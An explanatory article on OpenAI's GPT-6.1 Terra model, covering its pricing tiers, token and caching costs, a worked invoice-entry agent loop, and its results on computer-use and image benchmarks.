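# GPT-6.1 Terra: OpenAI's half-price mid-tier model of October 2026

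## What is GPT-6.1 Terra?

GPT-6.1 Terra is an AI model that OpenAI released on 26 October 2026. It takes in text and images and answers in text. OpenAI means it mainly for computer work such as filling out forms, reading technical drawings and drafting proposals. It succeeds GPT-5.6 Terra, released that summer, as OpenAI's mid-priced model.

OpenAI emphasizes high-volume work in its launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra*. Its example is a business that wants to automate reading incoming invoices and entering their details into accounting software. Each invoice is easy to process, but a firm may have thousands, so the cost per invoice matters a great deal. Developers can build the model into their own software, and ChatGPT subscribers can use it in ChatGPT Work and Codex. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on launch day, reports the model's safety tests,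 including tests of how it handles instructions planted by outsiders, how often it presents false statements as fact, and whether it respects warnings.

### The four tiers

OpenAI sells its current models in four tiers. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, recommends Astra, the flagship, for the most demanding reasoning, coding and professional work. Sol comes near Astra's performance at a lower cost. Luna is the fastest and cheapest, and is meant for large numbers of narrow tasks. Terra sits between Sol and Luna. OpenAI describes it more by kind of work than by level of intelligence, and lists visual reasoning, precise computer use and clear writing. The guide's suggested jobs include matching product photos to catalogue entries and comparing technical drawings.

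The GPT-5.6 family had three models. Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) introduced Sol as the flagship, with Terra in the middle. Astra now ranks above Sol, making Terra third of four, so "mid-tier" is less exact than it was in July.

| Date in 2026 | Release |
|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, as a preview |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, general release |
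| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, at first for a limited set of customers |
| September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 7 October | GPT-6 Sol starts to reach ordinary chat in company workspaces, under the name GPT-6 |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

GPT-6.1 Terra follows GPT-5.6 Terra. OpenAI's rate card for enterprise customers lists GPT-6 versions of Astra, Sol and Luna, but there was no GPT-6 Terra. OpenAI updates each tier on its own schedule, so a new version number doesn't mean the whole family was updated. The old and new Terra models are therefore a generation apart, while GPT-6.1 Sol came weeks after GPT-6 Sol.

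GPT-6.1 Terra was probably still the newest Terra in early December. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* and its help page on usage limits, as it stood on 5 December, both mention GPT-6.2 versions of Astra and Sol but not of Terra. This is weak evidence, because the help page still recommends GPT-5.6 Terra for everyday work and omits GPT-6.1 Terra, so OpenAI doesn't update it with every launch.

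### Tokens, effort and the specification

Language models read and write in tokens, units of data that are often a short word or part of one. Images become tokens too. Developers reach the model through an API, an interface that lets their own programs send requests and receive answers. They pay for input tokens (what they send), cached input tokens (what they send again, at a discount) and output tokens (what the model generates). Output includes the model's hidden reasoning, so a short answer can still be expensive. The standard rates for GPT-6.1 Terra are $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens.

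TrustList's *GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026), an entry in a software directory that draws on OpenAI's model page and changelog, gives the main limits:

| Feature | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|
| Input | Text and images |
| Output | Text |
| Context window | 1,050,000 tokens |
| Longest output | 128,000 tokens |
| Knowledge cutoff | 1 June 2026 |
| Reasoning effort | None, low, medium (default), high, xhigh, max |
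| Built-in tools | Web search, file search, image generation, code interpreter |
| Fine-tuning | Not available |

The context window is the most material the model can consider at once, including its instructions, any documents and screenshots, and its own earlier output. Its 1,050,000 tokens hold nearly 800,000 English words, at the usual rate of roughly three-quarters of a word per token. Few people will paste in that much text, but a long task operating a computer accumulates screenshots, which also take up space.

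The knowledge cutoff is the date at which the model's training material ends. If a sales tax rate changed in July 2026, Terra can apply the new rate only if it finds the change through web search or the user supplies it.

GPT-6.1 Terra returns only text, so it does everything else through tools. It writes a request in a fixed format, a separate program carries it out, and the result comes back to the model as new input. To create an image, for example, the model sends a request to an image generator. The code interpreter runs short programs that the model writes, and developers can add their own tools. The model can call tools only through the Responses API, the newer of OpenAI's two APIs for text models. A firm whose GPT-5.6 Terra application calls tools through the older Chat Completions API has to rewrite those requests before it can switch to GPT-6.1 Terra.

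Fine-tuning would mean training the model further on a customer's examples. Without it, a company that wants its invoices coded in a particular way has to explain the rules in its instructions to the model.

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it answers. At "none", Terra answers straight away. At higher settings, it first generates reasoning that the user doesn't see, which takes time and adds output tokens, though the price per token stays the same. OpenAI advises developers to start at "medium" and go higher only if the improvement justifies the wait and the extra tokens. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have the "none" setting, which fits Terra's role as a model for quick, repetitive jobs. OpenAI warns subscribers that a higher level does not always produce a better result and can't make up for a missing file or permission.

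A test score for GPT-6.1 Terra is hard to interpret without the effort level, because the same model can differ widely in score, speed and cost between the low and max settings.

### How the model enters an invoice

An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with tools until it has finished a task, choosing each step based on the result of the last, whereas a chatbot stops after giving an answer. Computer use is agent work in which the model operates software as a person would, by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. InfoQ's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Astra for Coding and Computer Use* (2026) describes the same ability in Astra as a move from generating responses to performing multi-step tasks directly in software. Computer use needs no special connection to a program, so it can work with the many older business programs that have no API, since nearly all of them have a screen.

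Suppose an invoice arrives from a firm called Northgate Paper, for $1,000 plus $80 tax, and Terra has to enter it in an accounting program. The model has no hands on the mouse. A small control program sits between the model and the computer, and the two of them go round a loop:

1. **Screenshot.** The control program captures the screen and sends the picture to Terra, along with the invoice and the user's instructions. The picture shows the accounting program's home page.
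2. **Reasoning.** Terra works out where it is and what to do next. It needs a blank bill form, and the "Purchases" menu on the left probably leads to one.
3. **Action.** Terra writes out a command, in this case a click at a certain point on the screen, and the control program performs the click.
4. **Check.** The control program sends a fresh screenshot. If the menu has opened, Terra goes on to the next step. If a pop-up about a software update has covered the page, the next step is to close the pop-up.

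In further rounds, Terra selects the supplier, then fills in the invoice number, date and amounts. The accounting program then calculates its own total, which Terra can compare with the $1,080 on the invoice before it clicks "Save" and looks for a confirmation message.

The check is easy to overlook, but it can catch mistakes that the arithmetic wouldn't reveal. A click that lands one row too low in the supplier list might pick Northern Paper instead of Northgate Paper, and the total would still be $1,080. Small error rates also add up over a long task. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and an invoice takes 20 steps, it will complete only about 82% of invoices without a mistake (0.99^20). At 99.9% per step, the figure is about 98%. An agent that checks its work before clicking "Save" can do better than these figures suggest, because it can correct its mistakes.

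Token use matters so much for this kind of work because every round of the loop adds a new screenshot and more output to the history of the task so far. A model that needs 15 rounds can cost less than one that needs 30, even at a higher price per token.

People can step in while the loop runs. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a user of the GPT-6 models can send a correction in the middle of a task ("book this one to office supplies") without losing the finished work, and a developer can raise the reasoning effort partway through, say for an invoice with handwritten changes, and lower it again for routine ones. Whoever sets up an agent decides how much it may do without asking. Entering a bill is easy to undo but paying one usually isn't, so a sensible setup would let Terra enter bills alone and ask a person to approve payments.

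### ChatGPT Work, Codex and the usage allowance

Subscribers don't need to build a control program, because OpenAI supplies one with the model in ChatGPT Work and Codex. OpenAI (2026) introduced ChatGPT Work on 9 July as an agent for longer tasks. It works across a user's connected apps and files, produces finished documents and spreadsheets, and lets the user follow its progress and approve important actions. Codex is OpenAI's tool for writing software. Terra was available in both products at launch on the Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu plans, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Terra for faster, better-performing AI agents*, a report for the technology news site SiliconANGLE (Wheatley, 2026).

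According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), Terra is available in Work and Codex but not in Chat, the ordinary conversation window. Members of a company or university workspace also need their administrators' permission to use both the model and the product they want to use it in.

Work and Codex share one usage allowance, which comes with the subscription and isn't a fixed number of messages. Long tasks use more of it than short ones, high effort generally uses more than low, and Fast mode, which speeds up responses, uses it at 2.5 times the standard rate. Failed tasks also count toward it. Depending on the plan, there may be a limit for each five-hour window and another for the week, and where both apply, a subscriber needs some usage left under each to continue. The Pro plans currently have no five-hour limit in Work and Codex.

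OpenAI tells subscribers that their plan "goes further" with GPT-6.1 Terra. According to the release notes, overall plan limits are unchanged, but by OpenAI's account a task uses a smaller share of the allowance than it did with the old Terra, and a much smaller share than it would with GPT-6.1 Sol or Astra. This makes no difference to subscribers who never reach the limit, but those who regularly run out before the end of the week could make their allowance last by moving routine work from Sol to Terra.

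It is harder to say how far a subscription goes with Terra, because OpenAI's list of usage estimates has no figure for it. For a Plus subscriber, OpenAI estimates 5 to 45 messages per five-hour window with GPT-6 Astra, 15 to 160 with GPT-6.1 Sol and 350 to 3,000 with GPT-6 Luna, counting only tasks that run on the user's own computer. Terra presumably falls between Sol and Luna, but that gap is too wide to plan around. A subscriber will learn more from running a few typical tasks and watching the usage meter in the settings. OpenAI bills API use separately, by the token, whatever plan the developer has.

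## What does it cost, and is that half the old price?

OpenAI's launch announcement puts GPT-6.1 Terra's standard prices 50% below those of both GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol. That figure is exact for Sol but understates the cut from GPT-5.6 Terra, where the price of fresh input fell by 50%, output by 58% and cached input by 75%. A customer's savings therefore depend on the mix of tokens in the work and on how many tokens each model needs to finish it.

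### The price sheet

OpenAI's *Flagship models*, the price list for developers, had these rates for GPT-6.1 Terra on 6 November, apart from the long-prompt column:

| Price per million tokens | Standard | Prompt over 272,000 tokens | Batch or flex | Fast mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $1.00 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $2.00 |
| Cached input | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.025 | $0.10 |
| Cache write, 30 minutes | $1.25 | $2.50 | $0.625 | $2.50 |
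| Cache write, 12 hours | $2.50 | $5.00 | $1.25 | $5.00 |
| Output | $5.00 | $7.50 | $2.50 | $10.00 |

According to OpenAI's rate card for enterprise customers, input rates double and the output rate rises by 50% once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens. TrustList gives the same rule for Terra in particular. The higher rates apply to the whole request, not just the tokens over the threshold, so a prompt of exactly 272,000 uncached tokens costs 27 cents and one with a single extra token costs 54 cents. Enterprise customers who use Codex through their ChatGPT login are exempt from the surcharge.

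Batch and flex both halve the price for work that can wait. A later version of OpenAI's *Flagship models*, from 21 November, still lists Terra at the flex rate but adds that OpenAI is winding flex down, with no retirement date yet. The same page introduces smaller discounts for eligible background requests, 30% if OpenAI can take up to two hours to finish and 40% if it can take up to eight. These discounts suit a firm that wants to read a day's invoices overnight. They suit computer use much less, because the model can't choose its next click until it has seen the result of the last one, so the delays add up when an invoice takes 20 requests.

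Fast mode doubles the standard rates, but even then none of GPT-6.1 Terra's rates is higher than GPT-5.6 Terra's was at normal speed. Regional processing, which keeps the work in a chosen part of the world, adds 10% where OpenAI offers it, bringing the standard rates to $1.10 for input and $5.50 for output.

### How caching works

Most business use of a model is repetitive, and caching makes the repeated input cheap. For example, a firm that processes invoices sends the same instructions with each one, and an agent resends the whole history of its task at every step.

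When a model processes a prompt, it calculates a set of intermediate values for each token and uses them to process the rest of the prompt and write its answer. OpenAI can store these values for the opening part of a prompt and reuse them when a later prompt starts with exactly the same text. The match has to start at the beginning, so if a developer puts today's date and time at the top of the instructions, nothing after it will match. The fixed material should therefore go first and the new invoice last.

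On the first request, OpenAI charges the cache-write rate for the stored part instead of the ordinary input rate, according to its caching guide. On later requests it charges the cached rate, which is 5% of the input price for GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol, and 10% for most of its other recent models. Caching instructions and reusing them once therefore costs 1.25 + 0.05 = 1.30 times their ordinary price, against 2 times without caching. Over ten requests, it costs 1.70 times against 10. The 12-hour option needs at least two reuses to save money. With one reuse it costs 2.55 times the ordinary price, against 2 without caching, and with two it costs 2.60 against 3.

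OpenAI caches the opening of a prompt only if it is at least 1,024 tokens long. At Terra's rates, 1,024 cached tokens cost about as much as 51 fresh ones, so a firm with 300 tokens of instructions and thousands of invoices would pay less if it made the instructions long enough to cache, say by adding worked examples.

### Half of which price?

GPT-5.6 Terra had already had one price cut before its successor arrived:

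| Price per million tokens | GPT-5.6 Terra, 9 July | GPT-5.6 Terra, from 30 July | GPT-6.1 Terra, 26 October | Fall from the 30 July price | Fall from the 9 July price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $2.50 | $2.00 | $1.00 | 50% | 60% |
| Cached input | $0.25 | $0.20 | $0.05 | 75% | 80% |
| Output | $15.00 | $12.00 | $5.00 | 58% | 67% |

OpenAI first cut GPT-5.6 prices three weeks after general release, taking 20% off Terra and 80% off Luna. *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the cuts to lower running costs, and *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (Axios, 2026) reports the same new rates. Terra's launch prices of $2.50 and $15 come from *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum. They are consistent with the new rates, since a 20% cut gives $2 and $12.

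OpenAI doesn't seem to have changed the old model's price again. OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed it at $2, $0.20 and $12 on 27 August, and the enterprise rate card listed the same three figures on 28 November. These are the right prices to test the 50% claim against, and the claim holds for every line. The price of a 30-minute cache write also fell by exactly half, from $2.50 to $1.25. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets GPT-6.1 Terra API Input Price at $1 Per Million Tokens* (2026) pointed out the day after launch that the reductions from GPT-5.6 Terra differ by token type.

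If both models use the same number of tokens, a customer who moves from the old Terra to the new one saves between 50% and 75%, whatever their mix of tokens.

But by October the old Terra was a flattering comparison. OpenAI's *Changelog* records that GPT-6 Sol came out on 22 September at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. For almost five weeks, this newer, higher-tier model cost the same as GPT-5.6 Terra for input and $2 less for output. GPT-6.1 Sol came out a week after GPT-6 Sol and halved the cached rate as well. A developer watching the price list would have had little reason to stay on GPT-5.6 Terra unless it did their particular job better. For someone who had already moved to GPT-6.1 Sol, every listed price for the new Terra is half what they were paying, so "50% lower" is accurate.

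### What do 10,000 invoices cost?

The cost of a job is the number of tokens of each kind times the price of that kind, added up. For example, a firm might have 10,000 invoices to read. Each invoice requires 2,000 tokens of fresh input (the invoice itself), 4,000 tokens of cached input (the firm's instructions and list of accounts) and 500 tokens of output. The whole job uses 20 million tokens of fresh input, 40 million of cached input and 5 million of output.

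On GPT-6.1 Terra, the firm pays $20 + $2 + $25 = $47. On GPT-5.6 Terra it would pay $40 + $8 + $60 = $108, so the saving is 56%. Here is the same job across OpenAI's range, at standard prices:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | 10,000 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 | $490 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $376 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $94 |
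| **GPT-6.1 Terra** | **$1.00** | **$0.05** | **$5.00** | **$47** |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.00 | $0.20 | $12.00 | $108 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | $4.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 | $10.80 |

Compared with Terra, Sol costs twice as much and Luna costs 90% less. A firm with simple, clean invoices should probably try Luna first.

These totals leave out cache writes. Writing the 4,000 shared tokens once costs half a cent on GPT-6.1 Terra, and each reuse keeps them in the cache for at least another 30 minutes, so a steady stream of invoices requires few writes. Very fast traffic requires more writes, because OpenAI stores cached tokens on individual machines and may send overflow requests to a machine that doesn't have them. Two hundred extra writes would add about $1.

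The automatic caching setting wastes more money. It stores the prompt up to the end of the latest message, which here includes the invoice. The firm then pays $1.25 per million instead of $1 for those 20 million fresh tokens, which raises the bill from $47 to $52. It gets nothing for the extra $5, since it will never send the same invoice again. Developers can avoid this by marking the end of the shared instructions as the point where caching stops.

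Tool fees can affect the total cost more than any of these factors. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, or one cent each, plus the tokens each search returns. Reading an invoice costs about half a cent. If Terra looked up every supplier online, the searches would add at least $100 to a $47 job.

### How reasoning effort drives the bill

Output is the most expensive kind of token, and higher reasoning effort usually means more of it. The firm may get the same few lines of data back at low effort and at max, and pay several times as much for them. With the input held fixed, the invoice job looks like this (the output lengths are illustrative, not measurements of particular effort levels):

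| Output tokens per invoice | GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-5.6 Terra | Output's share of the GPT-6.1 Terra bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | $32 | $72 | 31% |
| 500 | $47 | $108 | 53% |
| 2,000 | $122 | $288 | 82% |
| 5,000 | $272 | $648 | 92% |

The new model is cheaper in every row, but a firm that switches may not use the same number of tokens as before. If GPT-5.6 Terra used 500 tokens per invoice and the new Terra used 2,000, the bill would rise from $108 to $122 despite the lower prices. The break-even point is 1,720 tokens, about 3.4 times the old output. A firm could pass it without noticing by choosing a higher effort setting for the new model than it used for the old one.

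### Price per token and cost per task

Reading an invoice takes one request, but entering it into accounting software takes a series of them. The model reprocesses the history at each step, so later steps cost more than early ones.

Suppose the instructions take up 4,000 tokens and are already in the cache. Each round adds 2,000 tokens, mostly a new screenshot, which OpenAI bills as a cache write, and the model generates 300 tokens. The cost of one invoice is then:

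| Rounds | Tokens read from the cache | GPT-6.1 Terra | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 130,000 | $0.05 | $0.11 |
| 20 | 460,000 | $0.10 | $0.26 |
| 40 | 1,720,000 | $0.25 | $0.69 |

Going from 20 rounds to 40 multiplies the cost by about 2.4, because the model reads nearly four times as much cached input. Caching still greatly reduces the bill. Without it, the 20-round invoice would cost 53 cents on GPT-6.1 Terra instead of 10.

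Long tasks benefit most from the new prices because they consist largely of cached tokens, whose price fell by 75%. At 40 rounds, GPT-6.1 Terra costs 36% as much as GPT-5.6 Terra for the same number of tokens.

On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional computer tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6.1 Terra at medium effort cost about one-third as much as GPT-5.6 Terra. Although that is less than half, the price cuts alone could explain most or all of the saving on agent work with a lot of cached input. The new model may well use fewer tokens too, but this figure doesn't establish that.

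OpenAI uses a different measure to compare Terra with GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark, saying that Terra matches Astra at one-tenth of the price per token. That ratio is correct for both input and output, but the comparison doesn't show how many tokens each model used. If Terra needed twice as many, it would cost about a fifth as much as Astra per task. OpenAI has since priced the newer GPT-6.2 Astra lower, at $8 and $40, so Terra's rates are one-eighth of that model's.

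Multiplying the token and price ratios can also mislead. OpenAI says that at max effort, Terra uses less than a third as many tokens as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a quarter of the price per token. That should make Terra more than 12 times cheaper per task, but OpenAI's figure is about 9. The two ratios probably cover only part of the bill, such as output tokens, while the cost per task covers all of it. The cost per task is therefore the figure to trust, and a firm can measure it by running a few dozen of its own invoices through each model and dividing the bill by the number processed correctly.

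Mistakes can cost more than tokens. At 20 rounds each, 10,000 invoices cost about $1,030 on GPT-6.1 Terra and $2,640 on GPT-5.6 Terra. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would botch about 1,800 of the invoices. If a clerk on $30 an hour needs two minutes to fix each one, repairs add another $1,800, not counting the time it takes to find the mistakes. At 99.9% per step, repairs would cost about $200. The gain in accuracy would save this firm $1,600, about as much as the lower prices do.

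## How well does it read images and operate a computer?

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.1 Terra is far better at computer work than GPT-5.6 Terra and about as good as GPT-6 Astra. The only outside result is from simulated shopping, video and map sites, where Terra beat five other models, though none of them came from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Agents' Last Exam

OpenAI relies mainly on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) that a team led by the University of California, Berkeley published in June 2026. More than 250 professionals helped build it and supplied tasks from real projects they had already finished, according to *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026). It has 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, including manufacturing, law, agriculture and education, and leaves out physical work. The team published only 150 of the tasks, to make it harder for developers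 to train models on the rest.

Each task has to be a whole job, so applying a colour filter to a video would be too small. Moving a running cheetah into footage of another race qualifies because the agent has to track the animal, cut it out of each frame, place it in the new scene and match the colours.

One of the tasks OpenAI mentions is turning architectural drawings into a 3D model. Professionals would typically use a program such as Rhino or SolidWorks for this. All tasks run on the same machinery, so an attempt would go roughly like this (the measurements and the grading rule are illustrative):

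1. **Setup.** A script starts a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, with the drawings in one folder and the modelling program already installed. The correct 3D model sits in another folder that the agent can't see.
2. **Instructions.** The agent receives a written description of the job and of the file it has to deliver.
3. **Work.** The agent reads the drawings and finds, say, that a wall is six metres long and that its window starts 90 centimetres above the floor. It then builds the walls, openings and roof, either by clicking through the modelling program or by writing a script that generates the shapes.
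4. **Delivery.** The agent saves its 3D model in the output folder, the only place where it is supposed to write.
5. **Grading.** A grading script checks that the file opens. If it doesn't, the score is zero. If it does, the script measures how far the surfaces lie from those of the correct model and converts the distance into a score between 0 and 1.

The benchmark most often grades work with a pass-or-fail check followed by a quality score. Work that fails the check scores zero, even if it is a nearly perfect building in a corrupt file. Some outputs, such as video clips, need an AI judge, which answers narrow yes-or-no questions about them. The team rejects any task that it could grade only by asking a model whether the result looks right.

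There are two ways to add up the results. The average score gives partial credit, while the full-pass rate counts only tasks with full marks. They can be far apart, as the June results for GPT-5.5 in Codex, the strongest combination at the time, show:

| Difficulty tier | Tasks | Average score | Full passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 64.7% | 38.1% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 36.0% | 22.7% |
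| Last-Exam | 38 | 11.2% | 0% |

Across the tiers, that comes to an average score of about 42% but a full-pass rate of only 24%.

### How much better is the new Terra?

OpenAI found that, at medium effort, GPT-6.1 Terra cost less than GPT-5.6 Terra, scored 15 percentage points higher, and performed on par with Astra. Medium is Terra's default setting, so the comparison is reasonable. When Sun and colleagues repeated runs of the same tasks, average scores usually varied by one to three points. A 15-point gain is far too large to be luck, but Terra and Astra could still differ by a point or two in either direction.

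For absolute scores, the best guide is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the flagship's launch announcement, which lists each model's highest score at any effort setting:

| Model | Agents' Last Exam |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 48.7% |

If "on par" refers to Astra's best result, GPT-6.1 Terra scores about 59% at medium effort and GPT-5.6 Terra about 44%. GPT-6.1 Terra would then be ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship until September. If it refers to Astra's result at medium effort, both Terra scores could be lower.

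These are probably average scores with partial credit. In June, Claude Fable 5 running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a full-pass rate of 22% and an average score of about 40%. OpenAI's figure of 48.7% for the same model is much closer to that average. So the share of professional jobs that Terra gets completely right is probably a good deal lower than its score of 59%.

The average also combines professions with very different scores. The two strongest models in June averaged about 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and agriculture, but below 25% in education. Newer models have improved a lot since then, but the overall average is still a poor guide to performance in any one profession.

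It is also unclear how much of Terra's gain comes from better clicking. About a third of the published tasks name a graphical program as the main tool, but Sun and colleagues found that agents often avoided the program and wrote scripts instead. When they sorted the failures of one agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, about three quarters came from misunderstanding the job or taking the wrong approach. A model could therefore gain many points by learning more about architecture or writing better scripts, without becoming more precise with a mouse. Agents' Last Exam is good evidence that Terra can do more office work, but weaker evidence that it can handle a program operable only through the screen.

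### Is it really three times as fast?

OpenAI also says that Terra completes the benchmark's tasks more than three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026), a Chinese news report on the launch. The report notes that the performance and cost figures are all OpenAI's own.

The claim that Terra finishes in a third of Sol's time probably doesn't hold at every effort setting. *GPT-6.1 Terra vs Sonnet 5.5 vs Sol* (Aleinikov, 2026) cites tests by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which Terra, at max effort, generated 130 million output tokens and Sol 67 million. Those tests cover other kinds of work, but if the ratio were similar here, Terra would have to generate tokens almost six times as fast as Sol to finish that quickly. A threefold speed advantage is more plausible at medium effort, where Terra does less hidden reasoning.

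Speed also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the computer and manages its work. In June, GPT-5.5 took 48 hours to get through the 67 Near-Term tasks in a harness called OpenClaw, or 43 minutes per task. In a stripped-down version that the Berkeley team wrote, the same model took 20 hours, or 18 minutes per task, and scored slightly higher. When OpenAI launched Astra, it also sped up the Codex harness, and the 1.9-times-faster task completion it reported on a web-browsing benchmark includes both improvements. A firm that runs Terra in its own harness may see a bigger or smaller gain than OpenAI did.

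Terra's speed hardly matters for invoices processed overnight, but it matters a lot to someone waiting for an agent to fill out a form. *cua-speedrun* (2026), a study of the speed of computer-use agents, compares agents on performance, time and cost together. If all of OpenAI's claims hold at a single effort setting, Terra is a better choice than Astra on those measures for the kind of work in Agents' Last Exam, since it matches Astra's score, finishes sooner and almost certainly costs less.

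### The ninefold saving over Claude Opus 5.5

OpenAI's figure of a ninefold saving over Claude Opus 5.5 at max effort is lower than the twelvefold saving implied by multiplying its token and price ratios. Rounding can't explain the gap, because "over three times" as token efficient would make the saving more than twelvefold.

The figures are consistent if the token ratio covers only output and both models read about the same amount of input. Suppose a task costs $1 on Terra, with 62.5 cents for output and 37.5 cents for input. Opus 5.5 costs four times as much per token, so three times the output would cost $7.50 and the same input would cost $1.50. The total is $9, which matches OpenAI's figure. This split is a guess, and other assumptions would also fit. For example, Opus 5.5 might read more of its input from the cache.

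A bigger problem is that a ratio of two bills doesn't show how well either model did the work. In the Artificial Analysis tests that Aleinikov cites, Claude Sonnet 5.5 at max effort cost about 14 times as much per task as Terra, but it scored higher. Max effort may also favor Terra in the comparison, since some of Anthropic's models generate very many tokens at that setting. A fairer comparison would set each model to the lowest effort at which it does the job well enough.

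The jobs in this benchmark can take a professional days, so a failure can cost far more than the tokens. If Opus 5.5 finished 60 tasks out of 100 and Terra finished 50, Terra would be about 7.5 times cheaper per finished task, counting only tokens. But if, at those success rates, Terra cost $1 per attempt, Opus 5.5 cost $9 and each failure cost $200 of someone's time, Terra's ten extra failures would cost $2,000, while its cheaper tokens would save only $800. The ninefold price difference therefore matters most for work where mistakes are cheap to fix, or where both models rarely make any.

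### How well does it read images?

MMMU-Pro tests how well a model understands images, using college-level questions in subjects from art to medicine and engineering. A question might show a circuit diagram and ask for the current through one resistor. The questions are multiple choice with up to ten options, so guessing gains little, and the benchmark's creators removed questions that models could answer without seeing the image. In one version, the question is part of the image, so the model has to read it there.

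According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Terra beats GPT-5.6 Terra on MMMU-Pro at every effort setting and comes close to Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at a much lower cost. Because the improvement appears at every setting, it doesn't depend on paying for long reasoning, which suggests that firms reading drawings or scanned forms at low effort should benefit too.

But choosing the right answer about a picture is different from clicking on the right spot in it. A model may identify the right button and still miss it by a few pixels, a problem that *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes in an earlier phone-operating agent. ScreenSpot-Pro tests this skill separately by asking a model to locate buttons and icons in screenshots of professional software. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.9% on it and Astra 92.7%, so the flagships improved greatly within one generation. Terra may have improved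 similarly, but MMMU-Pro can't establish that.

### OSWorld and long desktop jobs

OSWorld tests desktop work more directly. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes the original version, in which each task starts from a saved virtual machine state with certain programs and files already open. The agent sees screenshots and responds with mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. When it finishes or runs out of steps, a script checks the machine to see whether the task is done. If the task is to add a column of totals to a spreadsheet, the script might open the saved file and check the numbers.

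Several models now beat the human score on a revised version of that test. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) therefore replaced the test's mostly short tasks with long workflows, in which the agent must carry information between programs and keep track of earlier records to produce a finished piece of work. This is closer to the work of a real accounts department, where an invoice, a purchase order and last month's ledger may all be in different programs.

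On the part of OSWorld 2.0 that runs without internet access, OpenAI reports scores of 72.6% for Astra and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with partial credit. In its simulated timings, Astra takes about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. Long desktop jobs were still hard for the best models in September, but these results can't be used to infer Terra's performance. They also can't be compared directly with scores on the later version 2.1, since a new version can change the tasks or the grading. Terra could match Astra on Agents' Last Exam, where scripts can often replace clicks, and still not match it on OSWorld.

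### An outside test: shopping with smart glasses

Shortly after Terra's release, researchers at Zhejiang University tested it in *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which looks at a future use of agents in which someone wears smart glasses and asks for help with whatever is in view. A person making a snack might ask the agent to add "these tortillas" to an online grocery order, then ask for a spread. A minute later, a clearer view of the packet may show that the agent picked the wrong tortillas.

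The main test has 200 tasks, nearly all of them shopping or finding a tutorial video, on simulated copies of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps. The agent has 20 steps per task. Grading is strict, so a shopping cart has to contain the right products in the right quantities and nothing else. Chen and colleagues ran the tasks in three ways. In the first, the agent received complete written instructions. In the second, it received the original requests and the whole video from the glasses before it started. In the third, the video and any new requests arrived while it was working.

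| Model | Written instructions | Video in advance | Video during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6.1 Terra** | **94.0%** | **84.0%** | **87.0%** |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 92.0% | 76.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 89.5% | 76.5% | 76.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 89.0% | 66.0% | 62.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.5% | 40.5% | 39.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 41.5% | 41.0% |

The first column is the closest to ordinary office use. Terra completed 188 of those tasks and ByteDance's Doubao 184, with one attempt at each task, so the two are practically tied. Terra has a much clearer lead on tasks that require it to interpret video as the situation changes. It completed 174 of them, 22 more than Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in second place. This independently supports OpenAI's claim that Terra combines visual reasoning with computer use.

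Terra did worse when the wearer changed a request late. On 98 tasks with a follow-up request, it succeeded 89.8% of the time when the follow-up arrived while it was working and 81.6% when the follow-up arrived after Terra had stopped. DeepSeek's model fell much further, from 73.5% to 53.1%, often because it added the right new item but left the old one in the cart. Similarly, if someone in an office corrected an invoice after the agent had entered it, the agent might add a second entry without removing the first.

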